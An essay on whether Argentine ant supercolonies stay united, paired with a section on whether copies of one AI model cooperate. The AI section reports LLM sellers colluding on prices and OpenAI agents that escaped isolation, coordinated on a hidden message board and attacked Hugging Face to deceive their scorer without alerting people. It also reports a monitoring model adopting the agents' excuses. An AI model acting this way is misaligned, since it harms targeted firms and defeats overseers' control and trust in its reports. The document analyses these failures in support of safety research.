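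Supercolonies are also young compared with species. The overseas ones have been separate from their South American sources for only about a century, and those at Otamendi lasted about three years on average. A supercolony that disappears from one place can survive elsewhere, so its lineage may be older than its time at any one site. Still, many native supercolonies share a mitochondrial type, which suggests a fairly recent common ancestor. For now, supercolonies resemble separate species more in how they behave towards each other than in how different they have become.

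Adult Argentine ants can't leave one supercolony and join another, though individual chimpanzees and elephants can switch societies. Moffett compares the ants to cells in a body, where the immune system attacks any cell with the wrong chemical markers on its surface.

The same attacks keep odour uniform within a supercolony. Moffett argues that if a mutation gave a queen and her offspring a foreign odour, their own colony would soon kill them, because young queens stay in the colony instead of leaving to start new ones. Workers thus accept a stranger with the right odour from hundreds of kilometres away, but kill an ant with the wrong one even if it comes from the next nest or their own.

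## Do supercolonies stay united over decades?

Argentine ant supercolonies can stay at peace internally for decades, but they can still lose territory. In California, a rival has taken over sites the Large Supercolony used to occupy, and elsewhere some populations have shrunk without any known rival. The clearest sign that a supercolony might be breaking up comes from northwestern Spain, where ants of the main European supercolony sometimes fight each other, though far less than ants of rival supercolonies do.

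Words such as "fragmentation" and "collapse" can refer to any of four changes:

| Change | What happens | Do members stop accepting one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hostility | Ants of one supercolony start to fight each other | Yes |
| Replacement | A rival supercolony takes over part of the territory | No |
| Local collapse | The ants disappear from a place | No |
| Genetic divergence | Allele frequencies in different parts of a supercolony become less alike | Not necessarily |

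A supercolony could therefore lose half its land and still be at peace, or diverge genetically for a century without a fight.

### Fighting inside the main European supercolony

The ants of Galicia, in northwestern Spain, belong to the main European supercolony. *Genetic divergence and aggressiveness within a supercolony of the invasive ant* (Sanmartín-Villar, Cruz da Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on ants from six nests there. In a preliminary test in August 2019, workers from a nest called Carril Garden had killed all 20 of the workers from Pontevedra that they met.

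The researchers collected ants in March and September 2020. In each season they paired workers from different nests, testing 20 pairs for each of the 15 nest combinations. They filmed each pair for ten minutes, counted only bites as aggression, and checked after 24 hours whether any ants had died.

In March, none of the ants fought while the camera was running, although a few died within a day in two of the combinations. In September, ants from 13 of the 15 combinations fought at least once. These five combinations show how much the results varied:

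| Nests tested in September | Pairs that fought | Ants dead after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Carril Garden and Reboreda | 50% | 20% |
| Carril Coast and Pontevedra | 25% | 35% |
| Trabanca and Pontevedra | 20% | 30% |
| Carril Garden and Pontevedra | 20% | Under 7.5% |
| Carril Coast and Reboreda | 0% | 17.5% |

Across all 15 combinations, 13% of the pairs fought, whereas nearly every meeting between the main and Catalonian supercolonies had been fatal. The Galician ants took an average of 5.4 minutes to attack each other, compared with 0.7 minutes to attack a native ant, *Myrmica rubra*. When the researchers paired Carril Garden with Pontevedra again, few ants died, so the result that had prompted the study did not recur.

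One of the controls makes the fights harder to interpret. Ants collected from the same nest at the same time never fought. But when the researchers put ants collected in September together with ants collected from the same nest in March, fights broke out in 10 to 20% of dishes for three of the five nests they could test, about as often as between ants from different nests. The March ants had spent six months in the laboratory, which may have changed their odour or their template. So ants from a single nest can fight this often after six months apart, without having become separate colonies.

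Season may explain why earlier researchers saw no fighting in the region. Giraud and colleagues collected their ants in spring, when the Galician ants were peaceful too. But Sanmartín-Villar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found no fighting within supercolonies when they tested Argentine ants in October and November. Something about these nests, or how the researchers kept and tested the ants, must also matter.

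The Galician ants fall into two genetic groups, a northern and a southern one, but they fought within these groups as well as between them. If the supercolony were splitting in two, ants should be peaceful within each half and hostile to the other. On average, 9% of pairs from the same group fought, compared with 16% of pairs from different groups, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Neither the distance between two nests nor the share of alleles they had in common predicted fighting.

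The same research group later looked for stronger hostility on islands, where ants should be more isolated. In *¿Se fragmenta la supercolonia?*, Fraga-Cimadevila, Cordero-Rivera and Sanmartín-Villar (2025) searched 11 Galician islands and found Argentine ants on three. People or animals can reach all three by bridge or at very low tide. The researchers paired workers from these islands with workers from other islands and from the mainland, then counted the dishes that contained a dead ant after 24 hours.

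Few ants died when ants from two different islands were put together, or when island ants were put with ants from a distant part of the mainland inhabited by the northern group. More died when island ants were put with ants from the nearest mainland nest. Deaths occurred in 64% of these dishes for one island, but in only 8% for another. The researchers suggest that the island and mainland ants have diverged, and that a nasty neighbour effect (more aggression towards neighbours than strangers) adds to the hostility.

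That explanation requires some contact between the neighbours. Direct contact is unlikely, because the coordinates put each island nest about 1.4 to 6.5 kilometres from the mainland nest it faced, and workers forage over tens of metres. The high average for neighbours also depends on three pairs of nests that gave very different results. The researchers counted deaths but didn't film the ants, so they can't show that every ant died in a fight.

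### Has an introduced supercolony already split?

The best candidate for a completed split is the Corsican supercolony, a third European supercolony that Blight and colleagues described in 2010. It resembles the main supercolony in its odour and genetic diversity, and ants from the two show little aggression towards each other. Genetic differentiation (F<sub>ST</sub>) between the two is only 0.06, compared with about 0.5 between the main and Catalonian supercolonies. Moffett and Helanterä have both suggested that the Corsican ants descend from the main supercolony and diverged after becoming isolated.

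If so, a supercolony can divide within about a century. But the Corsican case also shows that such a division can be unclear. Fraga-Cimadevila and colleagues report that ants within the main supercolony in Galicia fight each other more than main-supercolony ants fight Corsican ants. Biologists still count the Galician ants as one supercolony and the Corsican ants as a separate one, so the label depends partly on which ants researchers happened to compare first.

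Sanmartín-Villar and colleagues ask whether the Catalonian supercolony might have formed in an older split. That seems unlikely, because its ants carry a mitochondrial type that the worldwide comparison found in no other introduced supercolony. A separate shipment from South America explains this better than a split in Europe.

The Galician fights are consistent with Moffett's view that shared cues can hold together a society of any size, because staying united depends on those cues staying alike. The evidence from Europe suggests that the cues usually stay alike for a century, though there may be exceptions where ants are isolated.

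### The Lake Hodges supercolony takes over

California's Large Supercolony has faced a more serious threat from outside. In 2023, Whyte and colleagues wrote that a single supercolony occupied nearly all of the species' range in California, with several small, distinct supercolonies in the south. The Berkeley dissertation has since revised that account.

The first chapter of *Evolution of Invasive Ant Supercolonies Across a Dynamic Social Landscape* describes a resurvey of 20 populations across the state, which used behavioural tests, chemical analysis and DNA to identify the supercolony at each site. The DNA came from ants collected between 1964 and 2024, and the analysis used ultraconserved elements, which are stretches of DNA that have barely changed during evolution. Researchers can locate these elements easily because they are so similar in different ants, and then compare the more variable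 DNA beside them to work out how the ants are related.

The Large Supercolony has been in California for at least 60 years, but in the last 25 to 27 years it has lost many sites, all to the Lake Hodges supercolony. Biologists first identified the Lake Hodges supercolony near Escondido, in San Diego County, and it is more genetically diverse than the Large Supercolony.

The university has embargoed the full text until 31 August 2027, so only the abstract is public. The abstract describes the turnover as "extensive" but does not state how many sites switched supercolonies or where they are. Twenty sites are also too few to estimate how much of California the Lake Hodges ants now occupy.

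Even so, the result is surprising, because the two supercolonies had fought to a stalemate along their border near San Diego in 2004. Border fighting alone could hardly have spread the Lake Hodges ants across the state, since a border moving 50 metres a year, a rate native supercolonies can reach, would move only 1.25 kilometres in 25 years. If any of the lost sites are far from Escondido, people must have carried the ants there.

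Moffett doubted that a few foreign ants could do much harm to an established supercolony, so it is unclear how the newcomers survived. They would have a better chance where drought or poison had already removed the residents.

The dissertation's third chapter offers some support for the idea that pesticides played a role. It compares whole genomes from the two supercolonies over 23 to 25 years and reports mutations in genes linked to pesticide resistance and exploratory behaviour, which may help explain why the Lake Hodges ants spread. Californians use a great deal of pesticide against Argentine ants, so resistant ants could move into places where others had died. But the genes are only candidates, and researchers would still have to show that Lake Hodges ants survive the pesticides better and that they spread more where people used them.

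This does not mean that the Large Supercolony broke up, and the abstract mentions no fighting among its ants. The losses are also poor support for the dead-end argument's prediction that supercolonies decay from within, because here one supercolony lost to another organised in the same way.

### Populations that shrink or disappear

An Argentine ant population can also decline without losing territory to another supercolony. In New Zealand, Cooling and colleagues found that the ants had declined in urban areas on both main islands over 12 years. The decline was unexpected because towns usually provide the water and shelter the ants need.

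A longer record comes from Stanford's Jasper Ridge reserve, where Deborah Gordon and Katy Human began a survey in 1993. Twice a year, students and volunteers visit an average of 288 sites and note which ant species they find within 20 metres. According to Bay Nature, the Argentine ants spread quickly at first, but their range levelled off around 2001. Stanford University's *Stanford survey suggests climate change has reduced the presence of invasive Argentine* (2021) reports that the area they occupied shrank between 1994 and 2020, by 30% in autumn surveys and 27% in spring surveys. The range of the native winter ant grew by 70% in the spring surveys.

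The decline followed a severe drought from 2012 to 2015. The researchers analysed the decline with a structural equation model, which estimates direct and indirect effects along causal links chosen in advance. They found that the Argentine ants' retreat was directly related to changes in rainfall and summer temperatures, with some evidence of a further effect through native ants. These conclusions depend on whether the researchers chose the right causal links. Because the evidence comes largely from one drought, the ants might return after several wet years.

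The winter ants' role is also unclear. Gordon told Bay Nature that they may have pushed the Argentine ants out or moved into places the Argentine ants had left for lack of water.

Farther south, a large resurvey found no comparable decline. Menke and Holway (2020), in *Historical resurvey indicates no decline in Argentine ant site occupancy*, returned to 145 sites in coastal southern California 12 to 14 years after the original surveys. They searched within 25 metres of each original point for up to 45 minutes:

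| Type of site | Number of sites | Occupied in the original survey | Occupied in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 95 | 98% | 92% |
| Agricultural | 16 | 56% | 63% |
| Natural, mainland | 14 | 71% | 64% |
| Natural, Santa Catalina Island | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| All | 145 | 85% | 79% |

The real loss was even smaller than the overall decrease suggests. The ants seemed to have disappeared from seven urban sites, but a wider search found them within 100 metres at four of these. When the researchers repeated the urban survey in 2019, the ants they found outside the search circles were on average about 80 metres from the original points. The colonies had evidently moved or shrunk a little, perhaps because residents watered their gardens less or used pesticides.

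Menke and Holway cite similar findings from elsewhere. Resurveys in northern California found that the ants had spread slowly over decades, and records from Bermuda show that they persisted for about 60 years. Menke and Holway caution that few researchers have followed introduced ants long enough to tell whether decline is common, and that most published accounts of declines cover small areas.

Together, the surveys suggest that Argentine ants can retreat a long way in some places while persisting in others, and that water explains much of the difference in California. The losses that Hathaway and colleagues found on dry soils at Torrey Pines fit this pattern. New Zealand fits it less easily because its climate is much wetter.

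These surveys recorded only whether the species was present. If Lake Hodges ants had replaced Large Supercolony ants at one of Menke and Holway's sites, the surveys would have counted the site as occupied both times. So the stable figures from southern California are compatible with the extensive turnover in the dissertation.

### Disease and genetic uniformity

A pathogen, such as a virus, might explain a collapse like the one in New Zealand. A supercolony could be vulnerable because its nests exchange food and workers, which gives a pathogen a way to spread, and because its ants may be so alike genetically that a pathogen able to kill one can kill most of the others.

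The tawny crazy ant, which also forms supercolonies, shows how the first weakness can harm one. Land managers in Texas have deliberately infected these ants with a pathogen they call Mn. Travis County's *Appendix T1 Tawny Crazy Ant Study 2025* (2025) reports that the pathogen became established in a supercolony spanning two nature preserves after the managers introduced it in April 2025. At another site, Pace Bend, the pathogen had spread throughout the supercolony, which did not expand that year. The managers expect that supercolony to decline further. Where supercolonies have already collapsed, native ants tend to become more diverse after five or more years.

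Peace between nests probably helps the pathogen spread, since ants that fought their neighbours would exchange less food with them. But the evidence from the county doesn't include a comparison with colonies that keep borders, or a test of whether genetic uniformity made the ants more susceptible.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of uniformity. Suppose a new disease kills every colony with a certain gene variant, which 30% of colonies in the native range have. If 100 colonies overseas descend from 100 unrelated sources, about 30 of them will die. If all 100 descend from one source and share its variants, there is a 30% chance that all of them will die and a 70% chance that none will. The average loss is 30 colonies in both cases, but the uniform population is far more likely to lose all 100.

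Real supercolonies are less uniform than this, because their members still differ at many genes. Argentine ants also have collective defences against disease, called social immunity, that don't depend on individual resistance. For example, they clean infectious spores off one another. *Pathogen evasion of social immunity* (2023) investigates how pathogens get past these defences in workers from the main European supercolony. All the ants came from one population near Sant Feliu de Guíxols in Spain, so the experiments could not compare uniform colonies with diverse ones.

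Low genetic diversity is at best an incomplete explanation for the decline of Argentine ants in New Zealand. These ants probably descend from the same ancestral supercolony as the Large Supercolony, which has lasted in California for at least 60 years. They may, however, have lost more alleles when they were introduced to New Zealand, probably from Australia. To link the decline to disease, researchers would have to find a pathogen that was more common or more deadly in the failing populations than in the surviving ones.

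### How quickly do separated parts diverge?

Parts of a supercolony that no longer exchange queens and males will slowly become different by chance, even if both live in the same conditions. If each part passes on n sets of genes in every generation, the expected differentiation after t generations is about

F<sub>ST</sub> = 1 − (1 − 1/n)<sup>t</sup>

With 10,000 sets of genes, 130 generations, roughly the time since people first recorded the ants in Portugal, would produce an F<sub>ST</sub> of only 0.013. A new population founded by a few queens can diverge much faster. If two groups each start with three unrelated queens and the sperm of one male per queen, each group has nine sets of genes, and the expected F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.11 after one generation.

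Argentine ants in Galicia fall into two genetic groups, one northern and one southern. Using seven microsatellites from 24 workers per nest, Sanmartín-Villar and colleagues found an average F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.13 between the groups and 0.02 within them. They think the groups are diverging where they live. But the northern group also included ants from a site near Barcelona, some 900 kilometres away, while the nearest southern nests, at Pontevedra, were only about 20 kilometres from northern ones. That pattern looks more like a few long journeys in cargo than gradual divergence along the coast.

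The difference is not unusual for this supercolony either, since Giraud and colleagues had found almost the same value among populations whose ants did not fight.

Natural selection can cause divergence, as well as chance. A 2024 preprint, *Population genomics of the invasive Argentine ant (Linepithema humile)*, looked for signs of selection in the genomes of three introduced supercolonies: the main European one, the Catalonian one and one from Chile. The researchers sequenced the pooled DNA of 100 workers from each supercolony and 100 from the native range. Pooling gives good estimates of how common each allele is in a group, but it doesn't show which alleles occur together in the same ant.

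All three introduced supercolonies had low genetic diversity and differed strongly from each other. Much of that difference probably predates their introduction, since they seem to descend from different native supercolonies. The difference is therefore not evidence that a single supercolony is breaking up.

The more important finding is that all three supercolonies showed signs of positive selection, in which a useful variant becomes more common, and many of the genes involved were the same. Some of these genes affect the nervous system. The overlap suggests that the ants met similar conditions overseas and adapted in similar ways, although bottlenecks can leave patterns in DNA that resemble selection.

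They also found signs of balancing selection, which keeps several variants of a gene in a population, in many genes for chemical signalling. This is some evidence against the idea that selection overseas removed variety in the genes for colony odour, but it doesn't refute it. Ants also use chemical signals to find food, follow trails and recognise queens, and the genes under balancing selection may serve those purposes.

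### Does low diversity win?

In California, a more genetically diverse supercolony has been replacing the more uniform Large Supercolony. Tsutsui, Suarez and Grosberg proposed that genetically uniform colonies displace diverse ones, and the Large Supercolony's earlier success seemed to support this. Its replacement counts against the proposal as a general rule.

The Lake Hodges supercolony won every site that changed hands, so these sites amount to a single case and don't establish that more diverse supercolonies win. The Lake Hodges ants also differ from their rivals in ways other than diversity, including possible resistance to pesticides. Greater diversity may have helped indirectly, because a varied population is more likely to contain a rare resistant ant when people start using a new poison, but nobody has tested this.

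The preprint also weakens the opposite expectation, that a supercolony with little diversity cannot adapt. The Large Supercolony spread across California despite its low diversity and held most of its range there for decades. The replacement shows that a supercolony doesn't have to be unusually uniform to compete with another, because the Lake Hodges ants are more diverse and still accept one another.

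## Do copies of one AI model cooperate with one another?

Copies of one AI model can cooperate on a large scale when they have similar tasks and can communicate, but the evidence so far does not show that they cooperate because they are copies. In pricing experiments, giving two copies different instructions weakened their cooperation more than replacing one with a smaller model did. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents jointly attacked a company's computer systems, but nearly all of those whose motives investigators examined were seeking the same information, and they did not all run on the same model.

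### Why people expect copies to cooperate

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights (its learned parameters) and on the instructions and other information it receives. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies start with the same knowledge and tendencies, and they can exchange text, code and files much faster than people can.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people pay too much attention to how intelligent a single AI will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital. For example, people can copy AIs, merge them, or distil them (train one model to imitate another). Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes a passage in which he asks what a company would be like if all its workers and managers were AIs. He expects such companies to differ from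 today's in how they grow, coordinate and improve, but says he is only 25% sure his description is roughly right.

Patel's argument concerns companies that want their AIs to work together. It is less clear whether copies would cooperate without being asked, or when their instructions set them against each other. Copies with identical weights can still have conflicting goals, as when two rival firms each tell a copy to win the same contract.

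Copies might still cooperate because they tend to make the same choices. Suppose that two copies each decide whether to cooperate. Both receive 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it receives nothing and the other receives 5. Each copy gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. But if the two make the same choice with probability q, the expected scores are

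- 3q for a copy that cooperates
- q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q for a copy that doesn't

Cooperating gives the higher expected score if q is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies with the same input and no randomness in their output would always make the same choice. However, philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. In practice, copies usually have different inputs, so their choices may differ.

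### Drexler's reply

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI systems will not inevitably cooperate against people's wishes. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of part of that report, examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a very capable and self-interested AI. Drexler concludes that people can easily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions, and could therefore use very capable AI to work on problems such as AI safety.

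An example with invented numbers shows why copies are a difficult case for this argument. Suppose one AI writes a program containing a hidden flaw, and others check it. The flaw stays hidden only if every checker conceals it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If the checkers decide independently, the flaw stays hidden 35% of the time with ten checkers and only 0.5% of the time with fifty. But if the checkers are copies that always make the same choice, it stays hidden 90% of the time, however many there are.

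A company could make the choices less alike by using different models or giving the checkers different information. It could also reward checkers for reporting each other. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) compare this with programmes that offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. They note that collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly, and that members generally must detect and punish cheating to keep it stable. Rewards for reporting might have less effect on copies that cared only about a shared goal and not their individual scores.

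Drexler's conclusion depends on people setting up the systems carefully. Without that care, two very capable AIs might still collude. Neither collusion nor its absence is logically necessary, because one can imagine groups of capable AIs that would cooperate and others in which a member would betray the rest. Experiments are therefore more useful than general claims about what intelligent systems would do.

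### Copies that set prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI sellers in a simulated market would keep prices high without an agreement. Most sellers were copies of a freely available DeepSeek model with about 32 billion weights. In each round, every seller chose a price after seeing its costs, its earlier plan, and its recent prices, sales and profits. Sellers usually saw their rivals' past prices too, but they could not send messages.

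Each unit cost a seller $1. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, at which neither could earn more profit by changing only its price. Their joint profit was highest at the monopoly price of about $1.92.

The researchers told patient sellers to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and short-sighted sellers to consider only the current round. They ended a run when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. These are averages from ten runs of each combination:

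| Sellers | Rounds until prices met the 5% test | Price | Increase over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted copies | 159 | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted copy | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient copies, one without data on its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion-weight models | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |
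| Patient copy and a trained Q-learning program that no longer learned | Never | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient copy and a Q-learning program that kept learning | Never | $1.58 | 8% |

The price is better evidence of collusion than the number of rounds, which measures how long prices took to become similar and stable. The short-sighted copies also settled on similar prices, but these were competitive. Under the paper's demand formula, two sellers charging $1.80 each earn about 47% more than two charging the competitive price.

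Sellers don't need to be copies to keep prices high. In the researchers' theoretical model, a seller that undercuts its rival gains once but then faces competitive prices in every later round. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from keeping the high price, and N the competitive profit. Keeping the high price pays if the seller's discount factor, the weight it gives to profit one round later, is at least

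(D − C) / (D − N)

If D is 15, C is 10 and N is 6, the discount factor must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. If the rival notices undercutting only a quarter of the time, the minimum rises to about 0.83. The same reasoning applies to firms run by people, so high prices alone are not evidence that copies have a special loyalty to each other.

In this market, having the same aim mattered more than having identical weights. Two copies with different aims raised prices by 10%, while models of different sizes with the same aim raised them by 21%, though the models of different sizes took longer to settle on similar prices. In one representative run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually came to follow it.

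But the two models belong to the same family, so they may behave similarly despite their different weights. The Q-learning programs differed much more from the DeepSeek copy. They learn by trial and error which prices earn the most, and they had been trained only against other Q-learning programs. Their failure to collude with the DeepSeek copy doesn't show what two language models from unrelated developers would do, and Keppo and colleagues did not report a test of such a pair.

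### More sellers and different instructions

The researchers also increased the number of patient copies. They compared every result with the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the larger groups look more competitive than they were, because the competitive price falls as sellers are added. In the paper's demand model, it is the solution of

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where p is the price and s is each seller's share of the market. If the other market settings stayed the same, this gives the following increases:

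| Patient copies | Rounds until prices met the 5% test | Price | Competitive price for this many sellers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Never | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues measure every increase from $1.47 and report increases of 36% for three copies, 11% for four and 3% for five. The corrected figures still show prices falling sharply with more than three sellers. But three copies reached the full monopoly price for a market of their size, and five copies did not compete fully even though they never settled on a common price. The price for five copies is the average of the lowest final-round price in each run, so the other copies charged at least as much.

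This trend may not hold for thousands of copies. These sellers could only watch one another's prices, while copies that can exchange messages might find it easier to agree. The test for stable prices also becomes stricter as the group grows, because the whole group fails if a single seller is outside the 5% range.

A smaller set of tests used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs of each combination. Two patient copies charged a very high average price of $2.31. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average fell to $1.04, barely above cost. The weights were the same in both cases, so one additional instruction was enough to cause the drop.

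However, the GPT-5-mini copies were not especially good at colluding. They charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, so by the demand formula each earned only about 7% more than under competition. Both models in these experiments are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of cooperation arose unintentionally in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can take actions such as running programs) on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for others in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

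*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

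Each agent had to break into a test program through a specified flaw. ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible in about 30 to 40% of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many wrote that an automated scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had succeeded. Information about the scorer could help all of them, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find that information.

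The agents were copies of more than one model. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI also selected 1,196 records of agents that had used the main board, of which 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol. Sol accounted for about 10% of these records but about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its agents may have joined less readily, or fewer of them may have been running at the time.

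Most of the agents that OpenAI launched did not take part in the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of the total. The investigation covered only these participants, so it can't show whether the others would have cooperated if they had found the board.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. In three to six cases, agents considered alerting people, but none did.

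### How well did the agents work together?

The agents divided up work, shared tools and asked each other for help. One agent took over another's research because both had the same task and the newcomer had more computing time left. It then organised much of the work on deceiving the scorer and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments traceable to it.

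Some agents also risked their own success to help the group. For example, they tried experiments that could crash their own runs, or arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. An agent could not benefit from what others learned after its own run ended. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

This generosity had limits, since agents that volunteered often believed they had little chance of passing anyway. One agent that gave up a large remaining budget under pressure from others had concluded that its own chances were already close to zero. Another removed a risky test shortly before submitting its work because it estimated that the test was more likely to ruin its own task than to help.

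Coordination also failed at times. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Having many agents gave the group more chances to experiment but made it harder to coordinate.

The agents achieved some things that the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But during the period under investigation, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They also mistakenly believed, from their reading of the paper about ExploitGym, that OpenAI had set up the check they were trying to get around. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they kept trying to defeat the nonexistent check. Similar weights may have made them more likely to interpret the paper the same way, but the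 investigation did not test this.

### Can copies recognise one another?

The agents could identify others with the same task, but this is different from recognising copies of the same model. They called these agents "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams with them. When they wrote their reasons for helping, they usually mentioned peers, a team or a collective, not shared weights.

Running on the same or similar models may still have helped the agents communicate. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to lack essential context. They suggest that the agents may have implicitly shared context because their models and tasks were the same or similar.

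Having similar weights did not help agents identify who had written a message. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another, triggering an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A signature can show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which model wrote them or whether the writer was trustworthy. At least one agent seems to have relied on a signature without checking it.

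The investigators also used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, because there was too much material for them to read themselves. These copies often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no case in which Sol had lied, but they could not rule out that it had.

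This is weak evidence that Sol favours its own copies, because most of the records came from the other model. Sol may simply adopt the viewpoint of whatever it reads. Even so, this is a problem for anyone who uses copies of a model to check its behaviour, because the checker may repeat the errors or excuses of the agent it is checking.

### A shared task or shared weights?

Most of the evidence from the incident can be explained by a shared task. An AI analysis sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully:

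| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent or division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were trying to learn something useful for their own tasks, while only about a fifth expressed a wish to help others. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. In reply, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful.

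That explanation does not easily account for the agents that harmed their own chances to benefit the group. But their willingness to help could have come from training rather than from recognizing copies. A researcher quoted by the investigators said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could not examine this training because it was outside the scope of their work.

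An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks to groups of copies and to groups of unrelated models with similar abilities. The researchers could tell some agents that the others were copies of themselves, and tell the rest that they were not, whether or not this was true. If a shared task were the only cause of cooperation, agents should cooperate equally in every condition. If agents favoured copies, they should cooperate more when they believed the others were copies. If similar habits made cooperation easier, groups of actual copies should do better whatever they were told.

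The researchers would also have to test copies whose tasks conflicted, because agents with compatible tasks have reasons to cooperate whatever model they run on. The pricing experiments included a mild conflict between a patient copy and a short-sighted one, which cut the price increase by more than half.

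## Where does the comparison between ants and AI copies hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best in that neither ants nor AI copies need to know each other as individuals to work together, so their groups can become very large. It fails mainly on goals and control. The ants of a supercolony all follow the same evolved rules, while people can give AI copies opposing tasks or shut them down. Unlike native ants, people can also plan a response to a rival.

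### The argument step by step

The argument that ant supercolonies are a warning about AI has five steps:

1. Individuals that share an identity do not fight each other.
2. A group without internal fighting grows larger.
3. Larger groups displace their rivals.
4. AI copies share even more with each other than the ants of a supercolony do.
5. AI copies could therefore gain a decisive advantage over their rivals, including people.

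The claim about identity is true of ants only if "identity" means the colony odour, not similar genes or a shared species. AI copies share their weights, but nobody has shown that shared weights affect copies the way a shared odour affects ants. Having more in common doesn't by itself make copies more peaceful.

The evidence that peace between nests increases ant numbers comes mostly from laboratory colonies, and some field evidence suggests otherwise. Moffett cites research by Nicole Heller in which Argentine ants were at least as dense in Argentina, where they live in small, mutually hostile colonies, as overseas. He also thinks it is unclear whether modest-sized supercolonies are less successful than huge ones at exterminating native species. If size matters little, the harm to native ants comes mainly from nearby workers, and peace with nests hundreds of kilometres away adds little to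 it. By the same reasoning, a few hundred AI copies working closely together on one task might matter more than a million running separately.

### Who has made the comparison?

Hardly anyone seems to have compared AI copies with Argentine ant supercolonies in print, but several writers have made parts of the argument. Shulman (2010) came closest in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which is about hypothetical programs that would imitate a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He mentioned social insects as a parallel and defined an emulation superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

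Shulman expected such groups to be very productive. They could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and then delete the copy. They could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. To ensure an emulation's loyalty, they could test a saved version thoroughly and delete each copy before experience changed its values.

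He also explained how more productive emulations could become more numerous. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $1.00 an hour, and competition has pushed the price of the hardware it runs on up to the same amount. Emulations that earn $1.10 can outbid the others, which can then no longer afford to run. Peace increases the number of ants because fewer workers die and more collect food, but cooperation among copies can increase their numbers only through money, because someone must pay for the computers.

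In another of his examples, a country destroys its enemy in a first strike but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies. Argentine ant supercolonies likewise lose millions of workers at their borders without becoming much weaker.

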